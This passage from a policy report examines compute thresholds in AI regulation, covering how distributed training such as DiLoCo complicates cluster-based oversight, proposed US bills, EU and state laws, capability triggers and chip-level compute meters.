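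A lack of chips is probably not the reason. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The forecast that Kumar and Manning relied on most assumed that the stock of chips would grow only 2.25-fold a year, and expected the rest to come from companies using more of that stock for AI. More likely, developers now put a larger share of their compute into reinforcement learning, smaller models and answering customers. The pattern of sizes from 2017 to 2023 predates reasoning models and may no longer hold.

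Based on Kumar and Manning's table, a regulator that can follow about 25 models would have to raise its threshold tenfold every two years. Their median is 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency cuts the compute needed for any given capability about ninefold over two years.

These two movements shift the two bounds that Goodman and colleagues described for supercomputers, and the gap between the bounds is shrinking by a factor of about 90 every two years. Suppose that at the end of 2024 a seriously dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP and regulators could cope with everything above 10^25. By the end of 2026 the two bounds would have met near 10^26. The dates depend on a starting point that nobody knows. A regulator can also gain some time by hiring staff or no longer tracking old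 models, and defenders may make a capability less dangerous before it spreads.

### Counts under a relative threshold

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP would rise from about 22 a year to 48. A threshold at about a third of the largest run would cover six to eight models a year.

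The steady count of models above the line would help an agency plan its work, but it does not make the threshold better at identifying dangerous models. If the largest run is now about 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that is 10^26, and the Anthropic models below 10^26 would still be exempt. Each new record run would also raise the threshold, while better methods reduced the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

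Kumar and Manning say the choice of threshold depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance behind the frontier. For hacking, distance probably matters, since defenders with newer models can find and fix the flaws that an older one would exploit. Help with making a biological weapon does not become much safer because a stronger model exists. A threshold that rises with the frontier would therefore free models from oversight that are as dangerous in that respect as before.

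## Experiments in training one model across separate sites

Better methods reduce the compute that a capable model needs. Researchers are also developing distributed training, which trains one model on hardware in several places at once. Distributed training doesn't reduce the total number of operations, so a threshold on training compute still applies, but it weakens rules that assume a large training run needs a large building.

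### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A language model learns in small steps. At each step the chips work through a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the real text, and compute a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for each parameter. Developers often divide this work by giving each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch, a method called data parallelism. The groups average their gradients and apply the same correction before the next step, which keeps the copies identical.

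Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its gradient stores a two-byte correction for each one. The gradient is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending it takes four seconds at 400 gigabits a second, a common speed inside modern data centres, but about 27 minutes at 1 gigabit a second. At the slower speed, sending the gradients for a run of 100,000 steps would take about five years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed.

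Developers can also split the model itself, so that each chip holds only some of its layers or part of each layer. These chips must exchange intermediate results many times in each training step, so they usually need even faster links.

### The DiLoCo cycle

The simplest way to cope with a slow link is to use it less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, developed a method that does this. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". Each cycle has five steps:

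1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text. It uses an ordinary training algorithm, the inner optimiser, and finishes with its own weights, θ_m.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its update, Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The sites exchange their updates and average them: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M, where M is the number of sites.
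5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, uses Δ to change the old weights θ. Every site receives the result, and the cycle starts again.

For example, if one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites finish with 0.90 and 0.94, their updates are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that average from the starting weight gives 0.92, the midpoint of the two results. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, so it moves the weight somewhat past 0.92 if earlier cycles moved it in the same direction. This produces better models than averaging alone.

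Douillard and his co-authors found that training across eight sites this way worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication. In the example above, exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut the sending time from five years to less than four days. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an independent attempt to reproduce the result with a 150-million-parameter model, reported a slightly less favourable result. Its eight copies caught up with ordinary training only at the end of the run, after 88,000 steps.

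The copies of the model diverge while each site trains alone, and averaging them wastes some of the training. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of an ordinary run to produce an equally good model.

### Smaller updates and less waiting

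Later versions of the method also compress the updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each site kept what it had not sent and added most of it to its next update, so little information was lost. With the same compression, the update for a model of 100 billion parameters would take about 22 seconds to send at 1 gigabit a second, instead of 27 minutes uncompressed at 16 bits per number.

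Google then reduced the time that sites spend waiting for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the model into 24 pieces. The sites exchange one piece at every step while they continue training. A central program, the synchroniser, merges the updates that have arrived, leaving out slow or broken sites and giving more weight to sites that have processed more text.

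This also helps with hardware failures, which are a serious problem for very large clusters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, training across eight separate sites kept 88% of the computing power doing useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training with software that works around failed chips. Google and Meta therefore have reasons unrelated to regulation to study distributed training.

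### Runs over ordinary internet links

The announcement *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same kind of link. In Google's simulation, eight data centres would need 0.84 gigabits a second with the new method and 198 with ordinary data parallelism. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

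That difference is tiny, but the models were small. The largest comparison in the paper whose total compute is easy to calculate used a model of 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU threshold is more than 300 times higher. The researchers found that the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, but nobody has published a comparison near 10^25 FLOP.

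Smaller companies and volunteer networks have trained models over the public internet. Their runs appear below with Google's. The compute totals use the formula from the section on national clusters, six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Total FLOP | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 | 33% on a broad knowledge test; Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 42% |
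| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Several, by invitation | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24% on the same test, about what guessing would give |
| Google (April 2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | Not announced | Close to ordinary training in Google's tests |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67% on the same test; Llama 2 70B scored 66% |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 5 US data centres | 6.6 × 10^20 | Stopped too early to tell |

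Covenant-72B used the most compute of these experiments. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were training 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model about a seventh of the size, was 82%.

Lidin and colleagues say each node was limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But at their compression settings, twenty updates total about 315 gigabits, which would take more than ten minutes to download at that speed. The limits probably apply separately to each of a site's eight chips. If so, a site would need about 4 gigabits a second for downloads, which a supercomputing centre could easily provide but few homes could.

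The comparison with Llama 2 70B is also rough, because Meta's model learned from different data and nearly twice as much of it. Meta's model did better on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, described Covenant-72B as a model that would have been pleasant to use in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

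Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used far less compute. Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos split each copy of the model across 16 chips in different places, so no site needed to hold all of it. The chips exchanged intermediate results, compressed 64-fold, over links of roughly 1 gigabit a second. They trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one data centre. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Covenant-72B's text, because it only wanted to show that the system worked. Another company, 0G, advertises that its training framework has handled 107 billion parameters, but a model's size is a poor guide to how much compute was used to train it.

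Individuals can also take part. The company Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. Reinforcement learning may suit distribution even better than pre-training, because the machines that generate a model's answers can work from a slightly outdated copy of it. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, and the machines generating answers did four times as much computing as those updating the model. If a law doesn't count the computing used to generate answers as training compute, it could leave out most of the computing in a run like this.

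### Comparison with frontier runs

Training across several buildings, a different kind of distribution, is already routine for the largest models. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. Meta connects the buildings with a fast dedicated network and synchronises at every step, which avoids any loss of quality. It keeps the groups of chips that communicate most within one zone of a building, and the connections between buildings mostly carry gradients, which make up about 11% of the traffic.

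Limited electricity is the main reason to split training across sites. Meta expects future runs to need millions of chips, more than the power grid can supply in one place, and is preparing to train across regions more than 200 kilometres apart. To test this, its engineers connected clusters through spools of fibre up to 500 kilometres long. NVIDIA has trained a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks for the same purpose.

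Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that 10 gigawatts of data centres could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used for xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, or about 1/20 of the EU threshold and 1/200 of the American one.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. But Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, the largest comparable run from the year before, so growth may already be slowing.

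To estimate how large training runs over the internet could get, Epoch AI looked at networks that have recruited many volunteers or investors. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. A training network that fast would do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU threshold. Bitcoin's mining equipment cost about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that any network will gather enough chips this decade.

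Even without reaching the frontier, these networks limit how far a legislature can usefully lower a threshold. Rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it, but a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would already be close to the amount of compute that loosely organised groups can use without a large data centre. Enforcing the law against them would be much harder than enforcing it against a dozen large companies.

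### What distribution changes for each kind of rule

Linking machines got around the supercomputer limits of the 1990s, but splitting a training run across sites makes a threshold on total FLOP slightly stricter, because the total includes wasted operations. If eight sites waste a third of their operations, a model they train with 10^25 FLOP meets the EU threshold but is only about as capable as one trained at a single site with 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

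Rules about the size of a cluster are more vulnerable, because it is no longer obvious what counts as one cluster. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as one machine. They would be two clusters under a rule that measures each building, but probably one under the American rule on remote access, which adds up linked data centres. Meta's plans to link regions hundreds of kilometres apart will make this question more common. Regulators could define a cluster by whether its parts train the same model, but they would then need to know what the machines are doing.

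Outsiders also find large clusters by their power supply and buildings, as Epoch AI did in Inner Mongolia. This still works when a company spreads a run over several very large campuses, since each is conspicuous, but it works less well for runs on many ordinary-sized sites. Even seeing all the sites doesn't show that they are training the same model.

Jurisdiction is the third difficulty. The *OpenDiLoCo* researchers trained one model on machines in three countries at once. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors, who joined and left as they liked. Software chose which of their updates to accept and rewarded them through a blockchain. To stop such a run, a government could order operators on its own territory to disconnect their machines, but the others would carry on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the lack of an off switch, since a regulator has no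 single point of control to target.

Laws that attach duties to a release, such as the EU act, are less affected by distributed training because they apply wherever the training took place. A distributed project also usually has an organiser that chooses the design and publishes the result, as Covenant AI did. Regulators may still disagree over whether people who only lend chips are also developers.

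### Several states pooling national clusters

Governments could use distributed training openly and lawfully. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, suggests that nations could contribute computing power from their own data centres without sending sensitive data to a central facility, since only model updates would have to cross borders. Google's experiments suggest that partners would not need identical chips, because models trained on two generations of Google chips performed as well as models trained on one. Combining chips from different manufacturers would take more engineering.

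By the estimates in the section on national clusters, Germany's JUPITER would need 120 days for 10^26 FLOP, Isambard-AI in England 530 and LUMI in Finland 630. Together they could do it in about 85 days. Splitting the training across three sites would waste perhaps a fifth of that compute, if Epoch AI's trend for eight sites also holds for three of unequal size. JUPITER alone could train about as good a model in 97 days, so its owners would save less than two weeks by joining the other two sites.

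Pooling helps more when no partner has a much larger machine than the others. LUMI, Isambard-AI and Abu Dhabi's Oracle cluster would each need more than nine months to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but together they would need less than five. States that could not cross the threshold alone in a reasonable time could therefore do so jointly. A cluster could also join for only part of a run. When Google quadrupled the number of sites for part of a small model's training, the run finished in 62% of the usual time.

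In the European example, JUPITER would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations, Isambard-AI 1.6 × 10^25 and LUMI 1.3 × 10^25. The partners would jointly have completed a run above 10^26, but no single host's records would show one. An official who read only one country's records would miss the run, even though each host had reported honestly.

The organiser, however, would have the full total. In Google's system, every site sends the synchroniser a count of the tokens it has processed, which is used to weight the updates. Multiplying the sum of these counts by the number of active parameters and by six gives a good estimate of training compute. The synchroniser needs only ordinary processors, so the partners could run it in any country, and their choice could decide which regulator can most easily obtain the record.

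The legal duties depend on who the developer is. The EU act would treat a joint European body like a single ministry, and its duties would depend mostly on whether it released the model. In New York and Illinois, a body owned by several governments might argue that the exclusion for governments covers it. A joint company would have a weaker argument.

### The governance papers and their countermeasures

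Several papers from 2026 broadly agree that distributed training weakens compute regulations that depend on finding large clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a developer could arrange its hardware to avoid registration and monitoring, and that regulators must design their rules with this in mind. Barnett treats distributed training as one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model with a large amount of compute outside monitored facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade, though it leaves open whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier.

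Rahman and Barnett work at MIRI, and Barnett is mainly concerned with an international agreement that would prohibit training above a set level. Such an agreement could fail after a single successful violation, so it needs very reliable monitoring. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not suit systems based on legal liability or on reports from companies. The California and EU laws mostly work in these ways. A reporting law can survive some evasion if the leading developers comply.

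The countermeasures they propose are:

- **Memory limits.** Barnett and Rahman suggest limiting the memory of clusters that nobody monitors. In a DiLoCo run each site normally holds the whole model. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, and training needs several times that, so a memory limit also restricts the size of the model.
- **Lower limits on cluster size.** Governments could require smaller clusters to register. Barnett treats this as a fallback, because officials would have to track many more owners and intrude on more of them.
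- **Chip tracking.** Factories that make advanced chips are few, so governments could record where new chips go. Barnett thinks this is much easier than finding chips already sold, and expects some states to refuse to include those in military data centres.
- **Whistleblowing and forensic accounting.** Rahman recommends both. People who work on a large project know about it, and the project has to pay for its equipment. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if a state recruited them for a secret programme.
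- **Network monitoring and intelligence.** Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, but Barnett doubts that this would catch a competent adversary, and would also give intelligence agencies a role.

Chip tracking is the most useful of these for national clusters, because other governments can learn from it how much computing power a group of states could combine. It would be less reliable for China, which makes many of its own chips and has smuggled in others. Whistleblowing is probably weakest inside a defence ministry, where revealing a project may be a crime.

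Memory and size limits would do little about a pool like the European one. Its clusters are far above any limit for unmonitored sites, and their owners advertise them. The problem is that each government holds only part of the record. Current threshold laws impose duties on the developer but not on the hosts, so the partners would have to agree among themselves to add up their shares and report the total to a regulator.

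## Proposals to repair or replace fixed thresholds

Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed addressing the weaknesses of a fixed compute threshold by changing the number more often, or by basing the trigger on the developer, the model's abilities or the chips instead. Few of these ideas are law, and most of their supporters had private companies in mind.

| Proposal | Already law | Only proposed |
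|---|---|---|
| Updating clause | EU Commission can amend its line; California, New York and Illinois require regular reviews | Automatic formula for changing the number |
| Lower fixed line | 10^25 FLOP in the EU | 10^25 FLOP in American federal law |
| Relative threshold | None | Line at a set fraction of the largest run |
| Entity-based threshold | $500 million revenue test for fuller duties in three states | Tests based on AI spending |
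| Capability trigger | EU Commission can consider test results | Government safety standards for models; risk limits |
| Duties on use | California's reviews before release or extensive internal use | Shutdown capability; limits on using AI for AI research |
| Monitoring in chips | None | Meters that count operations; chip licences |

### Advice on scope in California

In September 2024 Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible triggers for regulation into four kinds: the developer's size, the cost of the model (including compute), the model's test results, and its impact, such as the number of users. It recommends choosing a trigger that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups should use company size, and one meant to prevent cyberattacks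 should use hacking tests.

They add three practical considerations: how early a developer can know the figure, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two. On the third, they point to earlier AI rules in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and very few complied. SB 53 also leaves that decision to the developer.

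They conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it works best, if used at all, as an easy first filter. They also warn against ordinary measures of company size, since DeepSeek was small but influential, while a huge company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after they published, follows this advice only in part, because it combines compute with revenue, one of the ordinary measures of size.

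The Carnegie Endowment's study of November 2026, also led by Singer, examines how to carry out the law. It describes which companies to cover as one of the design choices California faces at the start, and predicts that these choices will shape the state's approach for years. It also calls for stronger testing, better information on serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

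### Powers to update the threshold

The EU has the strongest power now in force to update a threshold. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, without passing a new law, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the AI Act has no formula for updating it. The paper cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. That would match the American states' threshold, but the presumption would no longer apply to the kind of model McCandlish described.

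Even if the threshold becomes outdated, the Commission can use an annex to the act to consider a model's size, training data, cost, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues point to this flexibility because they think regulators should be able to replace a measure as well as change its threshold.

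California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition. If it did so by the deadline of 1 January 2027 and legislators passed the change that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds in the meantime. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal research group's comments on the working group's draft, predicts that better algorithms and distillation will make thresholds obsolete in this way.

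None of these powers helps much when the developer is a government. A new EU threshold would apply to a European ministry that released a model, but New York and Illinois would exempt governments at any threshold. An agency could also update the threshold on time without studying the danger, as presidents did with the supercomputer limits.

### A lower fixed line

Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 FLOP for federal law is the main current example of a lower threshold. It would cover general-purpose models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and it would be as easy to calculate as the present threshold. It would also put more national clusters, such as LUMI and Isambard-AI, within reach of the threshold.

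Lowering the threshold tenfold would help only temporarily. If efficiency tripled each year, the benefit would be gone in about two years. A second tenfold cut, to 10^24, would bring the threshold close to the compute used in training runs that loosely organised groups have completed over the internet.

### Relative thresholds

Kumar and Manning forecast a fairly steady number of new models each year under a relative threshold, which follows a simple formula:

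threshold = r × largest run so far

A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run would be 10^26 FLOP if that run used 10^27. SB 53 moves towards this kind of rule by calling for a definition that fits frontier models.

Raising the threshold in step with the largest training runs works badly for a state with a fixed machine. JUPITER would need 120 days to reach 10^26 FLOP today. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, the threshold would be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in two years, which JUPITER would need more than five years to reach. Yet if training efficiency tripled each year, a 120-day run on JUPITER would by then have nine times the effective compute it has today. A national project could therefore train a much stronger model while falling further below the threshold.

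Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, and a secret government run would not move the line at all.

A relative rule can use dates instead of operations. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest letting companies use a model to automate AI research only after some period, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. An auditor would need the date training ended and a way to tell which work counts as automated research. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members call their ideas tentative.

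### Entity-based thresholds

An entity-based threshold applies to the developer, whatever compute it used for a particular model. The three state laws use one only to decide which developers have the heavier duties. The Great American AI Act of June 2026, an early federal draft, required revenue above $50 million for a company to count as a frontier developer at all, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

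A state laboratory may sell nothing, so spending looks like a better test than revenue. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. By the earlier cost estimates, $5 million now buys very roughly 10^25 FLOP, which is about the EU's threshold.

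That $5 million will buy more compute as chips get cheaper. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, as reported earlier, and efficiency grows threefold, the effective compute of a model costing just under the limit would grow about fourfold a year, compared with threefold under a fixed FLOP threshold.

A spending test could also miss a publicly funded training run unless the law set a price on the computing time. A 10^25 run on JUPITER would take about 7 million chip-hours, worth some $12 million at $1.80 an hour. But a public research group may pay nothing for time on a public machine, and a ministry may pay for its chips, electricity and staff from separate budgets. The test would also need to cover governments, and a defence ministry could keep the relevant budget secret.

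### Covered models in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, about seven weeks after the draft. Their version uses an entity-based threshold, which sets requirements by the size of the developer. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, describing coverage as tied to "substantial AI research and development investments". Sponsors expected the bill to cover only a handful of companies.

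Trahan has since revised the bill, and two competing bills have appeared. None of the three is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them mainly by the powers they would give a regulator. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
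- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the subject of the SAFE AI Act as "frontier" AI but gives no figure for compute, revenue or spending. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. The regulator could still impose a compute limit, because the draft would let it require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and compute is the most obvious input.

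There is also disagreement over who should do the checking. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology, and preferred a competitive market of independent verifiers. That arrangement suits companies that want access to American customers. A foreign ministry that didn't plan to release its model would have no reason to hire a verifier, and the Commerce Department would have no release to block.

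The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so the states' 10^26 threshold could remain alongside a federal definition. The June draft dropped the requirement that an incident cause actual harm before a company must report it. That requirement probably kept the Hugging Face hack outside SB 53.

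Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, or in mid-2028 if Congress passed it early in 2027. The Commerce Secretary, however, could order emergency halts almost at once. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its level each year, it would fall to about a fifth over those 18 months.

### Capability tests as the trigger

A capability trigger applies duties to a model that reaches a set result on tests of dangerous skills, such as finding software flaws. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can check. They consider test results promising because such results measure the danger more directly than compute does. But experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust, and because testing must wait for a finished model, many supporters would still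 use compute to choose which models to test. The EU already allows the Commission to use test results on models below 10^25 FLOP.

Lifland and colleagues would have government measure the capabilities of leading models with a broad index, including some private tests so that companies can't prepare for them. They would prefer to eventually measure risk instead. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous a company's work was, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1% existential risk per month. Twelve months at that limit would add up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe, and no assessor can measure such a risk with any precision. They admit that this system would depend heavily on a competent and honest government.

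If a ministry releases a model for anyone to download, tests have an advantage over compute because outsiders can run them without knowing how the model was trained. Regulators could identify a dangerous model made with very little compute, or one whose developer reported a false compute total. If the ministry keeps the model private, nobody else can run the tests. A government would also set the risk limit for its own project, which makes Lifland and colleagues' warning about honesty more serious.

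### Duties on the use of models after training

Some duties apply when a developer uses a model, so they can address abilities that training compute doesn't reflect. SB 53 already contains a few. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a large developer's safety framework must explain how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased weights. These duties don't replace the threshold, because they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

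Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a stronger duty in their AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues would also regulate how companies divide their chips. In one version, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. A company with 100,000 H100s would have 5,000 left for everything else, and those would take about 19 months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

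Major companies already have the underlying technology for 15 of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari rated. The technology works best when the company running the model cooperates. Someone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to remove a model's built-in safeguards, though the company hosting the model can keep controls outside it. A state that hosts its own model could remove both the safeguards and the external controls.

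Customer checks could still slow a state that wants to copy a foreign company's model. In the earlier distillation example, a developer collected a trillion tokens of a large model's output. A company would probably notice one customer buying that much, but the buyer could spread its requests over many accounts. A rule on dividing chips between serving customers and doing research would make no sense for a defence ministry, which has no outside customers.

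### Monitoring built into chips

Governments could also get compute totals from the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to being usable. Cloud companies' billing records are ready now. Programs that recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use have reached 95% accuracy, but only with operators who weren't trying to hide it. Even that accuracy would cause many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 large jobs were AI training and the program misclassified 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, it would flag 95 training jobs and 45 others.

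Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggest that cloud providers count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data, and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. This would help with training runs shared between clusters. In the earlier example, each of the three European clusters would perform more than 10^25 operations, so a warning at a tenth of the American threshold would alert all three hosts. Someone would still have to work out that the warnings concerned the same run.

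Meters inside chips would go further, and the paper compares three designs. One puts up to 10,000 tiny security blocks on a chip, each with an allowance of operations that shrinks as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another uses a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure to watch the instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. The cheapest adapts the counters that Nvidia's chips already have, but those are easy to tamper with because engineers built them for debugging.

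If a government licensed 3,200 H100s for a run of 10^25 FLOP, each chip would receive an allowance of about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, enough for 90 days at 40% of peak speed. Once a chip had used its allowance, it would need a new licence. A count kept on each chip doesn't depend on which building the chip is in, so it would still work if training were distributed across sites. But the counts alone would not show whether the chips had all worked on the same model, and a regulator would still have to combine them.

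Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and another 4 years to put enough of the new chips into use. If work began now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips already in national clusters would have no meter, and China could leave meters out of the chips it makes. But for countries that depend on American chips, this is the only proposal that could give outsiders a direct count of a ministry's computing, provided an agreement or licence condition allowed another government to read the meter.

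### Agreements between governments

A common threshold would stop developers from choosing the country with the most convenient number, and it would help regulators compare reports. The three American states already share a threshold. The EU's is ten times lower, and the EU and the states differ on some counting questions, such as how to treat text generated by another model. A common threshold would therefore also need a shared way of counting.

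Mutual inspection would address outsiders' lack of access to state-owned clusters. Belfield has proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, together with a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that inspectors need only seals and records that reveal tampering, not tamper-proof hardware. It also finds that the tools a treaty would need most, including meters in chips and mathematical proofs of how a model was trained, are the least developed.

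Governments have been more interested in general commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that international meetings have shifted from safety to sovereignty, investment and AI adoption, although frontier rules in different places increasingly require companies to publish safety frameworks. A government that wants its own cluster to depend less on others has little reason to invite them in.

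On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China, which together received more than four-fifths of the AI computing power added since 2022, did not sign.

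Britain may reach both of them through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Those topics don't include a compute threshold. Negotiators would have to decide whether the independent checks applied to governments' own models, and states with military projects would probably resist such checks.

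### The sceptics and the case for a rough filter

Some critics go beyond Hooker's doubts about fixed numbers and think that no scheme based on compute will last. Ansari lists three ways, besides spending more compute when the model answers, to get a frontier-level model with less training compute than the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and enlarging a model that has already been trained. State laws count fine-tuning compute, which partly closes the first route. Bommasani and colleagues add that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and that the compute total does not reflect how many people use a model or what they use it for.

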